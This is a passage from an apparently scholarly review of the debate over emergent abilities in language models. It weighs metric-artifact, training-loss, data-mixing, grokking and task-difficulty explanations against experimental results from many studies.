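Another objection concerns the cut-off for the emergence score. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues called a result emergent only if it scored above 100, though that number does not appear in the main text of the conference paper. A cut-off of 100 would be strict, since GPT-3's two-digit addition, which rose from 12 to 56 to 100 per cent over its last three sizes, scores only 33. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but that would still exclude their own example of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The score depends so heavily on the number of models and the noise among the small ones that no single cut-off will suit every family. The objection weakens the count of five metrics out of 39, but it does not affect the result from Wei's list, because Wei and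 a co-author classified those tasks by looking at the curves.

The last objection is that performance on some tasks jumps even when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues say this happens under continuous metrics for modified arithmetic, chemical elements, French-to-English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. But a metric that gives partial credit need not be continuous. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, calculates what proportion of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences appear in a reference translation, then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. If any of the four is zero, the score is zero. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues show that even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, because it contains no four-word sequence.

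BLEU also rises steeply where it works as intended. If each word is right with independent probability p, the proportions of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 takes the score from 0.02 to 0.18 to 0.57. BLEU was also among the scores that stayed flat on Wei and colleagues' six emergent tasks while loss was already falling. The partial-credit tasks therefore do not support the conclusion Berti and colleagues draw from them. Wei and colleagues were right to conclude, more narrowly, that the falling loss did not explain why the scores jumped or let them predict the model size at which the jumps would occur.

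### Random seeds and two kinds of outcome

Both sides of this exchange usually rely on one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues studied many runs that differed only in their random seed. They conclude that the jumps are real in individual models and do not come from the metric, but need not occur at a fixed size.

In their main experiment, they trained small models to add long numbers, with 200 runs at each size. The models wrote the digits in reverse order, with hints that marked each digit's position. Training problems had up to 35 digits and test problems had 40, so the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. One set of models had six layers and varied in width, while the other had a fixed width and one to 12 layers. A second task, counting from one number to another, used 250 runs at each size.

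At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the run could handle the longer problems. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, but the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

A gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90, and the chance of success at four successive model sizes is 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score over many runs climbs from 14 to 31 to 65 to 82 per cent. A developer who trains one model at each size will most likely see scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent, and will report a sudden new ability between the second and third sizes. With different seeds, the jump might have appeared one size earlier or later.

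Zhao and colleagues then checked whether exact match had created the clusters. Exact match counts an answer as wrong if any one token is wrong, so they replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over all problems. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the runs still fell into two clusters.

They found the same pattern in real language models, though with a less natural design. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They ran the smaller model 80 times on each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero while the other reached 25 per cent, the level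 of guessing, or better. Above 20 per cent, every run scored at least around the level of guessing. With the larger model, this happened at 10 per cent.

At the 10 per cent mixture, the smaller model's loss on MMLU answers was also split into clusters. A statistical test for more than one cluster gave p < 0.001, which means that a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce such a result. In some conditions, loss separated groups of weak models that could not be told apart by accuracy. Loss on the general training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

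An experiment on English grammar shows most clearly how the runs differ. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. Only the second rule gives correct English. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences that distinguish the rules, 80 runs with three layers clustered around 70 per cent. The six-layer models were more consistent in the rule they applied, with most runs scoring 100 per cent and some scoring zero because they applied the wrong rule.

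These results count against the strong form of the metric argument, because the clusters stayed separate under a continuous measure. They also count against taking thresholds literally. On the addition task, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another), well before most runs succeeded. A curve drawn from single runs would therefore overestimate the minimum size needed for success. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

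How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. The addition models were small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. The Qwen runs all began from the same pre-trained model, and much of the difference between them was whether they had relearned an answer format, so they are a good model of a jump on MMLU but not of learning to reason.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the metric argument have since tried to make it easier to refute. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that any jump under exact match will become gradual under a continuous measure such as the probability of the right answer. It proposes that researchers fit a curve to that probability in models below the jump, use it to predict the model size at which accuracy will rise sharply, and then check the prediction against larger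 models. A break in the continuous measure would count as evidence of a real discontinuity. This is a better test than rescoring old outputs, because the prediction comes before the large model's result. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) offers some practical support for continuous measures. In one experiment, using such measures on small models helped predict which training data would work best for larger ones.

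Several studies, however, report sudden changes even under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues found that a tipping point remained when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, and Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous statistics at about the same point in training, including the spread of a distribution, its distance from a reference distribution, and word length. The ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual at that point. The agreement between the statistics is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single shift in a distribution can change both its spread and its distance from the reference. These changes also occur during training, and a model can change suddenly during training even if performance improves only gradually with model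 size.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a baseline relevant to the task. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a Brier score of 0.25, so a model family whose scores improve smoothly from 0.49 to 0.36 is still worse than that baseline. The gradual part of a continuous curve may lie entirely where nobody would say that the model has the ability.

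*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. This is a fair reading of the evidence. A jump that appears only under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is no longer good evidence of a sudden change in the model, but the argument about metrics does not show that a continuous measure will smooth out every jump.

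### When only a complete answer is useful

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds. For many uses it does, as when an accountant needs the right total. Some harmful uses also have thresholds, since an attack on a computer system that fails at the last step may do little damage.

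When a single mistake ruins a task, a jump in exact-match accuracy is also a jump in usefulness. If a new model raises the chance of getting each step right from 95 to 99 per cent, the share of fifty-step tasks it completes rises from 8 to 61 per cent. A developer who looks only at accuracy per step would see a modest improvement, even though a system that hardly ever worked for users now works most of the time.

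If the metric argument is right, users who need complete answers could be warned before a jump occurs. The first reason Wei gives for why emergence matters, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is that researchers cannot easily predict it from smaller models. They can if per-step accuracy rises smoothly and its link to complete answers is known. But the exponent that produces the jump also magnifies errors in the forecast. On a task of a hundred steps, a per-step accuracy of 98 per cent gives complete success 13 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent gives it 37 per cent of the time. In this case, an error of one percentage point in forecasting per-step accuracy puts the forecast of complete success off by a factor of nearly three.

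## The view that training dynamics set the threshold

On the training-dynamics view, an ability depends on how far training has gone, as measured by the loss, rather than on model size. A developer can lower the loss without adding parameters by training on more text. Because larger models tend to reach lower loss, a plot of scores against size cannot show whether an ability depends on size or loss.

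### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. All three had the same architecture and trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, tested it on twelve sets of questions, and plotted its scores against its loss.

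On each task, the scores of the three models lay on a single curve when plotted against loss. A checkpoint's score could be estimated from its loss, and knowing its size added almost nothing. When the researchers plotted the same scores against compute, the three sizes followed different curves on most tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and these largely shared a curve against loss too. Published results for two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, fitted the pattern, except that LLaMA with 65 billion parameters did worse early in training than smaller models at the same loss.

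Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve tasks. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A model with 6 billion parameters was still near chance level after 250 billion tokens, while another of the same size passed the threshold during the longer run. This is further evidence against a fixed parameter threshold.

The four tasks are MMLU, a similar Chinese examination set called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, so the shared threshold of 2.2 covers about two kinds of ability. Scores also rose gradually once the loss fell below that threshold, whereas GPT-3's addition scores jumped. Learning the answer format, which Zhao and colleagues hold responsible for jumps on MMLU, is probably not the whole explanation here, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from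 the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks improved later because they are harder.

Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with it. Their version sums the squared errors over all options. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5 if each letter is right equally often. The first model's score is half the second's, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

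Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability. On MMLU, the Brier score improved while the loss was still above 2.2, but it fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed that threshold. They suspect that the same thing happened on the BIG-bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest model did better on those tasks than spreading probability evenly across the answers. This calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, but the MMLU result does not.

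From these results, Du and colleagues redefine emergence by putting loss in place of size in the definition by Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The older observations follow from the new definition if loss depends on size in the usual way. For a fixed amount of training data,

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are positive constants, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears at loss η, the smallest model that has it has N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. With α = 0.3, halving the gap between η and L∞ multiplies that minimum size by about ten. Two abilities with slightly different loss thresholds can therefore first appear in models of very different sizes.

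A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only within this set of models, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how each model splits that text into tokens. A loss of 2.2 in one family may correspond to 1.9 or 2.5 in another. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found steep gains at a loss of about 2.1 in a different family, but the similar number is not evidence of a common threshold.

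Du and colleagues also point out that the average loss can differ from the loss on the answer to a particular question. For their account to work, performance on a task must improve once the average loss falls to a consistent level. Whether it does depends on how much of the training text concerns the task.

### Limited capacity and rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this using biographies of fictitious people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

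In one experiment, the researchers held the share of biographies in the training text fixed and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. In another, they held the size fixed and varied the share. When 1.28 million biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them. When they made up 40 per cent, it learned 80 per cent of the facts. The jumps also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so the exact-match metric did not cause them.

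Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by the limited amount of information a model can store. They assume that a thoroughly trained model uses this capacity in the way that minimizes its average loss. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text, and any given fact comes up with probability p within that share. Storing one more bit about the facts then lowers the average loss by r × p. This gain is the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts.

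The gain from storing one more bit about web text shrinks as the model grows. If the loss on web text follows a power law, C + A × M^(−α), one more bit lowers that loss by about A × α × M^(−(α+1)), and lowers the average loss by 1 − r times that amount. In a small model, this gain exceeds r × p, the gain from storing a bit about biographies, so it is best to use all the capacity for web text, and the model learns no biographies. Once the model is large enough for the two gains to be equal, all further capacity goes to biographies until it has stored them all.

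For example, if the two gains become equal at 100 million bits and the biographies take up 10 million, a model with a capacity of 100 million bits would store none of them, and one with 110 million would store them all. The average loss would not jump between the two, because at 100 million bits a bit lowers the loss by the same amount in either use. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the information a model stores changes suddenly.

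Setting the two gains equal also shows how rare a fact can be before a model fails to learn it. When r is small, the threshold frequency is

f ∝ M^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.3, making a model ten times larger lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^1.3, or about 20. If a fact must appear once in every million tokens for a model to learn it, a model ten times larger can learn it when it appears only once in every 20 million. Learning facts that are ten times rarer requires a model about six times larger.

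The researchers tested the formula by training models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80 per cent. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the theory predicted an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means a model ten times larger learns facts 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times. The theory correctly predicts an exponent above 1, but it would overestimate the benefit of a much larger model.

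Evidence from real models is less precise. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could reliably answer questions about more obscure subjects than smaller ones could, roughly as a power law predicts, though the exponent differed between families. Gu and colleagues judged obscurity by visits to Wikipedia pages because they could not count how often each fact appeared in the training text. They expect jumps to be less visible in mixed real data, because each kind of fact has its own threshold. They also saw a jump on the simple task of calculating the slope of a line between two points.

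Gu and colleagues' results support the claim that training conditions set the threshold, but not the stronger claim that size matters only through how far training has gone. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on text that was 20 per cent biographies, for 16 times longer than before. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. In Du and colleagues' terms, a model this small may never reach the necessary loss.

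Removing facts from the training data worked better than training for longer. If the share of biographies in the data is fixed, removing half of them doubles how often each remaining one appears. For the 410-million-parameter model, keeping half raised accuracy from near zero to 37 per cent, with an acceptable effect on general performance. Keeping 62.5 per cent left each biography too rare, and accuracy was near zero. This is strong evidence for the theory, because few other explanations would predict that a model learns more facts from a smaller set.

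### Memorisation and grokking

Memorising biographies does not help a model answer questions about a person it has never read about. For tasks that follow a rule, training can produce either a memory of the examples or a method that works on new cases. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, the model memorises the examples first and learns the method much later. The usual demonstration is addition with wrap-around, as on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 113, then 100 plus 20 is 7. A small network soon answers every training problem correctly but fails on all the others, and it learns to answer those only after much more training.

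*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Varma and colleagues' explanation of this delay in terms of circuits, which are parts of a network that together carry out a particular computation. A memorising circuit develops quickly, but it needs larger parameter values for every example it stores. A generalising circuit develops slowly and needs about the same parameter values however many examples there are. Training in these experiments penalises large parameter values, so with enough examples the generalising circuit incurs a smaller penalty, and continued training shifts the network from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

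Huang and colleagues added model size to this account. There are 12,769 possible problems when numbers wrap at 113. A network of width 64 learned to solve nearly all the unseen ones from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more. The outcome therefore depends on how the number of examples compares with the number the network needs to generalise and the number it can memorise. A network given too few examples to generalise just memorises them. If it has more than it can memorise, it may start to generalise before it has fitted all the training data, because only generalising can then lower the training loss further.

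These limits can make a larger model perform worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 examples, some very small networks solved a share of the unseen problems, but networks with widths of 24 to 40 solved none. They were large enough to memorise all the examples but too small for generalising to be more efficient than memorising. Networks larger than these began to succeed again. Researchers call this pattern of improvement, decline and renewed improvement double descent.

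Huang and colleagues produced something like an emergent ability by training networks on 3,000 addition problems together with subtraction problems whose answers were random. The random answers follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. Accuracy on unseen additions stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than the size that was enough for addition alone. Pre-training also mixes facts that must be memorised with patterns that follow rules, and Huang and colleagues propose that this mixture is one reason some abilities appear only in large language models.

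The study argues that a large network has capacity left over for a rule once it has memorised everything else. If so, doubling the number of random answers should have raised the size at which addition appeared, but it made hardly any difference. The sizes tested may have been too far apart to show the effect. The study also reports the best of three runs at each size, which is a better measure of what a network can learn than of what it usually learns. All the tasks were artificial.

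In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking with facts from Wikipedia. For example, a model that has learned who Barack Obama's wife is and when Michelle Obama was born could combine the two facts to say when his wife was born. Earlier work with artificial data had found that models learn to do this only if the training data contains at least about 3.6 combined facts for each simple one. The ratio in the Wikipedia data was about 0.5, so Abramov and colleagues used a language model to generate more facts. This raised the ratio to 8 for questions that compare two things and 6.25 for questions that link a chain of facts.

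They trained a small model on the enlarged data for up to 300,000 steps. It answered 96 per cent of comparison questions correctly when they involved facts it had never had to combine in training, against 59 per cent for a similar model trained without the added data. But on questions that required following a chain of such facts, the figures were 7 and 3 per cent. The model answered 93 per cent of chain questions correctly when it had already used the facts in other combinations, so it could follow some chains but had not learned a general method for doing so.

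The paper's headline figure of 95 to 100 per cent therefore applies to comparisons, the easier kind of question. Many of them ask whether two places are in the same country, and guessing would get about half of those right. The experiment also doesn't isolate the ratio as the cause. The number of combined facts in training for comparisons grew from 60 to 8,000, which might have helped at any ratio.

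Grokking is harder to define in ordinary pre-training, where a model is trained on most of the text only once and never fits all of it. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might fit some patterns, such as addition, while still fitting the rest poorly. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) looks for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the study compares the loss on samples of the training text with results on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

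This design can show that test results improve after the loss on related training text has levelled off. It is less useful for estimating how common such delays are, because the study concentrates on questions that the model answers correctly and consistently by the end of training. The model must have improved on any such question during training, unless it could answer it from the start. With only ten checkpoints, it is also hard to tell a sudden improvement from one spread over a tenth of the training run.

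Grokking is a problem for the idea of a loss threshold. In the small networks, training accuracy is already perfect when the ability to solve new problems appears, so the training loss does little to predict it. The ability depends on which of two solutions the network has reached, and both fit the training data.

### Equal perplexity, unequal abilities

Large language models with nearly the same loss can also have different abilities. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took models trained mainly on English and trained them further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Each run had two versions, one with 20 per cent English text and one with none. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on new text in the target language and tested the models on multiple-choice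 questions in that language.

| Model and language | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without English | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 | 1.82 | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 | 2.12 | 34.3% | 32.7% |
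| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

The clearest case is Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, where the run without English had slightly better perplexity in Basque but was more than seven points less accurate. In the smaller Llama 2, the run with English had about 7 per cent better perplexity, which might account for part of its lead. Perplexity does not account for the lead in the Gemma and Indonesian results, because the run with better perplexity again did worse on the questions. The runs with English scored higher in all six comparisons, so a lucky random seed is an unlikely explanation.

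Elhady and colleagues suspected that the models trained without English had lost some of their in-context learning ability. To answer the multiple-choice questions, a model has to know the language and work out from a few solved examples what sort of answer to give. The researchers therefore built a test that doesn't require knowing any particular language. A typical prompt lists groups of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and ends with a group for the model to complete. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 45 per cent. After training on Basque with English it scored 43 per cent, and after training on Basque alone it scored 20 per cent.

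In the run without English, the score on the in-context learning test fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly. The two runs had similar accuracy on the Basque questions until about step 3,000 of 10,000, when accuracy in the run with English suddenly rose by 8 points. After 1,000 steps, the parameters in the run without English had moved 15 times as far from their original values as those in the run with English. Its first ten steps changed the parameters more than the other run did in total.

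From this, Elhady and colleagues conclude that the sudden change of language causes large parameter changes that destroy in-context learning before the model has learned enough Basque to use it. They tested this by including English in the training data for only the first 1,000 steps. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored 42.4 per cent, almost the same as with English throughout, and had lower perplexity. This supports the claim about timing well, though in Indonesian the same treatment closed only about half of the gap.

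A second remedy used no English. At regular intervals the researchers replaced the parameters with a weighted average of 92 per cent of their earlier values and 8 per cent of their new ones. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored 41.4 per cent on the Basque questions. For Basque they averaged after every step, which by their formula amounts to making each step 8 per cent of its normal size. Yet when they instead cut the step size to 10 per cent in the smaller Llama 2, it learned Basque poorly and scored 27.4 per cent, no better than before training, whereas with averaging it scored 34.9. Their program may have worked differently from the printed formula, so the averaging result is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than the experiment with early English.

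Small parameter changes alone are not enough to teach the model to answer questions in Basque. The researchers also tried LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA preserved most of the model's in-context learning, its ability to follow examples, but raised accuracy on the Basque questions by less than one point.

### Whether loss causes the abilities

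These results conflict less with Du and colleagues' findings than they appear to. Du and colleagues trained their models from scratch and claim that loss predicts abilities when the training text, tokenization and architecture are fixed. Elhady and colleagues started from existing models, changed the mixture of text, and measured loss only in the target language. The run without English had probably become worse at predicting English, and measuring loss in both languages would have shown this.

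A more specific loss, perplexity on the answers to the test questions, did show the damage. Elhady and colleagues found that it rose sharply in the first steps without English, long before accuracy diverged between the runs with and without English. The revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* goes too far in saying that loss and abilities can "completely decouple" when the data changes, since even without English the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 29.5 to 35.2 per cent on the Basque questions as its perplexity fell. The survey also notes that in-context learning can be transient, which is another reason to doubt that a model permanently keeps an ability once it passes a given loss.

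The evidence does not support the idea that reaching a certain average loss causes an ability. If reaching that loss were the cause, two runs at the same loss should have the same abilities, and adding English to the first 1,000 steps should not have made a seven-point difference. Loss has a more limited causal role. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, so a model tends to learn whatever lowers it most. In Gu and colleagues' theory, a fact's chance of being learned depends on how much learning it would lower the average loss, and the current average matters only because it reflects how much the model could still lower the loss by learning other things.

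Within one training recipe, loss still predicts abilities better than parameters or compute do, so it is useful for forecasting. A developer who changes the data mixture, or continues training on a new kind of text, would have to re-establish the relation between loss and ability. Size also matters because it limits how low the loss can go and how much a model can store. Gu and colleagues' smallest models did not overcome that limit even after training on the same biographies thousands of times.

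## The view that mixed task difficulty hides steady change

A benchmark score averages results on questions that can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model may gain on some while it loses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that such opposite changes produce the flat stretch before a jump. They examined 56 models on six tasks, including arithmetic and question answering in Persian, and sorted each task's questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then recovered, forming a U-shaped curve. On easy questions, it rose, dipped and rose again.

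Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and four models of increasing size get these invented scores:

| Questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Hard | 25% | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| All | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

The overall score is flat for three models and then jumps by 22.5 points, although scores on both groups of questions change throughout. Between models 2 and 3, scores on the hard questions start to rise while scores on the easy ones fall. The jump comes when scores on the easy questions start to rise too, which is when Wu and Lo say that overall performance takes off. The overall score would still appear to jump if the two groups did not cancel exactly. For example, if 70 per cent of the questions were easy, the overall scores would be 42.5, 46.5, 44.5 and 66 per cent.

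This explanation depends on the dips in performance, because if each question simply became answerable at its own model size, mixing easy and hard questions would spread out the gains and make the average smoother. Such dips are plausible. For example, a very small model guesses when asked whether a kilogram of iron is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, while a somewhat larger one may have learned that iron is heavy and choose the wrong answer more often. The curve for easy questions also resembles the double descent that Huang and colleagues found in small networks, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the two have a similar cause.

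Even with the dips, the explanation accounts for the flat stretch better than for the steep rise. In the invented example, easy questions gain 20 points in the last step and hard ones gain 25. Sorting the questions by difficulty does not explain why either group improves so fast.

### How scoring and sorting affect the curves

Wu and Lo's main score is a form of Brier score that considers only the listed options. It rescales the model's probabilities for these options so that they add up to one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.06 in total, with the rest on words that aren't options. Rescaling raises the right option's probability to 0.25. A larger model that has learned the answer format might put 0.15 on the right option and 0.85 on the wrong ones. The right option's original probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.15, but its rescaled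 probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.15.

When Wu and Lo used the probabilities without rescaling, performance on arithmetic and Persian questions no longer fell with scale. Rescaling is still reasonable because it separates choosing among the options from learning the format. But dips in the rescaled scores show that models chose worse among the options, not that the right answer became less probable overall.

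The U shape for hard questions is also less pronounced when performance is measured by plain accuracy. Accuracy counts narrow and confident mistakes the same, so part of the U probably reflects growing confidence in wrong answers. This is a serious weakness in the explanation, since most of the jumps researchers wanted to explain were jumps in accuracy.

Sorting the questions by difficulty can create a similar pattern by itself. Difficulty here depends on how well models answered the questions, so a question is more likely to count as hard if middle-sized models happened to do badly on it. The hard group could then show a dip at middle sizes, and the easy group a bump, partly because of the sorting. But Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on three tasks without emergent jumps, so sorting alone probably did not produce it.

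Each of the 56 models is also a single training run, and the models come from different families. A dip across them could therefore reflect a change in the share of runs that succeed, as it did on the counting task Zhao and colleagues studied.

In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by training a series of models with the same ratio of training tokens to compute per token. They sampled 100 answers to each question from each model and calculated the share that were correct. For most questions, this pass rate rose steadily with model size. This is evidence against widespread dips, though a pass rate may not follow the same curve as a rescaled Brier score. Xu and colleagues did confirm that groups of questions within one benchmark improve at very different rates, and used those groups to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter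 model.

### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo used their finding to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It splits the benchmark into easy and hard questions and fits a separate polynomial curve to each group, using only models below the size at which the overall score starts to rise sharply. It then extends both curves to larger models and combines them into a forecast for the whole benchmark. This forecast must lie between the forecasts for the two groups.

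Separating the questions does not help if the forecaster fits the same kind of curve to both groups. In the invented example, a parabola through the first three easy scores predicts 35 per cent for the fourth model, and a parabola through the first three hard scores predicts 40 per cent. Their average is 37.5 per cent, the same as the prediction from the flat overall score, while the true score is 60 per cent. With ordinary polynomial fits of the same degree, averaging the fits to two equal-sized groups always gives the same result as fitting the groups' average.

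The benefit must therefore come from fitting different curves to the two groups. A U-shaped curve needs a polynomial of at least degree two, while a curve that rises, dips and rises again needs at least degree three. With enough models below the threshold, a forecaster could detect the start of the second rise in the easy questions before it appears in the overall score. Wu and Lo's own checks show that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of polynomial.

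Wu and Lo tested the method by comparing its forecasts with the actual scores of models above the threshold. They consider it effective, but they present the comparison as plotted curves, without error figures in the text. They also set the threshold by hand. Someone who knows where the jump occurred can place the threshold just below it, where scores on the easy questions may already have started to improve, but a developer who has trained only small models doesn't know where to place it or whether a jump is coming at all.

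*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that Wu and Lo's study focuses on multiple-choice questions and that a retrospective analysis may have limited predictive power. Wu and Lo also examined some tasks that require a matching written answer, but only as a supplement. The survey's overview table describes the study as exploring a power-law relationship between task complexity and model size, but Wu and Lo do not report one.

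### Tasks that need several skills at once

A question can also be complex because it requires several skills. Suppose it requires four, and a model has each one with the same independent probability q. The probability that the model has all four is q⁴, so steady gains in each skill improve performance on the whole task mostly at the end. The same happens when a long answer is scored by exact match.

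*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) used this argument to explain results in diffusion models, which generate images. The paper assumes that a model never forgets a skill and can do a combined task only once it has learned every component. Under these assumptions, the ability to do a task appears later and more sharply when the task has more components, and the image models showed a similar pattern.

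Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, developed a theory of combined language skills that starts from the fact that much of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model can't know which word a writer will choose. The remainder, called excess loss, comes from the model's failures. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its excess loss on that question is ln 2, or about 0.69.

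Excess loss can fall a lot while total loss falls only a little. Arora and Goyal use the formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 is the unavoidable part. For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05. Making both ten times larger reduces it to 1.83, a fall of about 11 per cent. But the excess loss falls from 0.44 to 0.22, so the model's own errors contribute half as much as before.

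To connect this loss to skills, Arora and Goyal imagine large sets of skills and short texts, with each text requiring a few skills chosen at random. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands each text, and they assume that the loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss. They define the model's competence at a skill as its success rate on texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on texts that require both.

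Their main result is that when excess loss falls by a factor of k, the theory guarantees at least the same competence at groups of k skills as it previously guaranteed at single skills. The proof groups texts into bundles. If a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts, at most 20 per cent of bundles of two contain a mistake, and halving the error rate to 5 per cent lowers that limit to 10 per cent. Multiplying parameters and data by ten therefore brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before, and another tenfold increase brings groups of four to that level. By the usual rule of thumb, each tenfold increase requires a hundred times more compute.

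The theory also implies that a model could not have seen every combination of skills in training. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than the number of texts in any training corpus. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must therefore be combining skills in ways it has not seen. This conclusion assumes that texts draw on skills at random, which is a large simplification.

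Arora and Goyal's result supports a delay more than a sudden jump. It gives minimum levels of competence, and the curve for pairs has the same shape as the curve for single skills, shifted to larger models. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually. The multiplication rule gives similar results when errors are rare, since two skills at 95 per cent each give about 90 per cent for the pair. It produces a long flat stretch only when models are still poor at the individual skills.

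### Tests of whether skills combine this way

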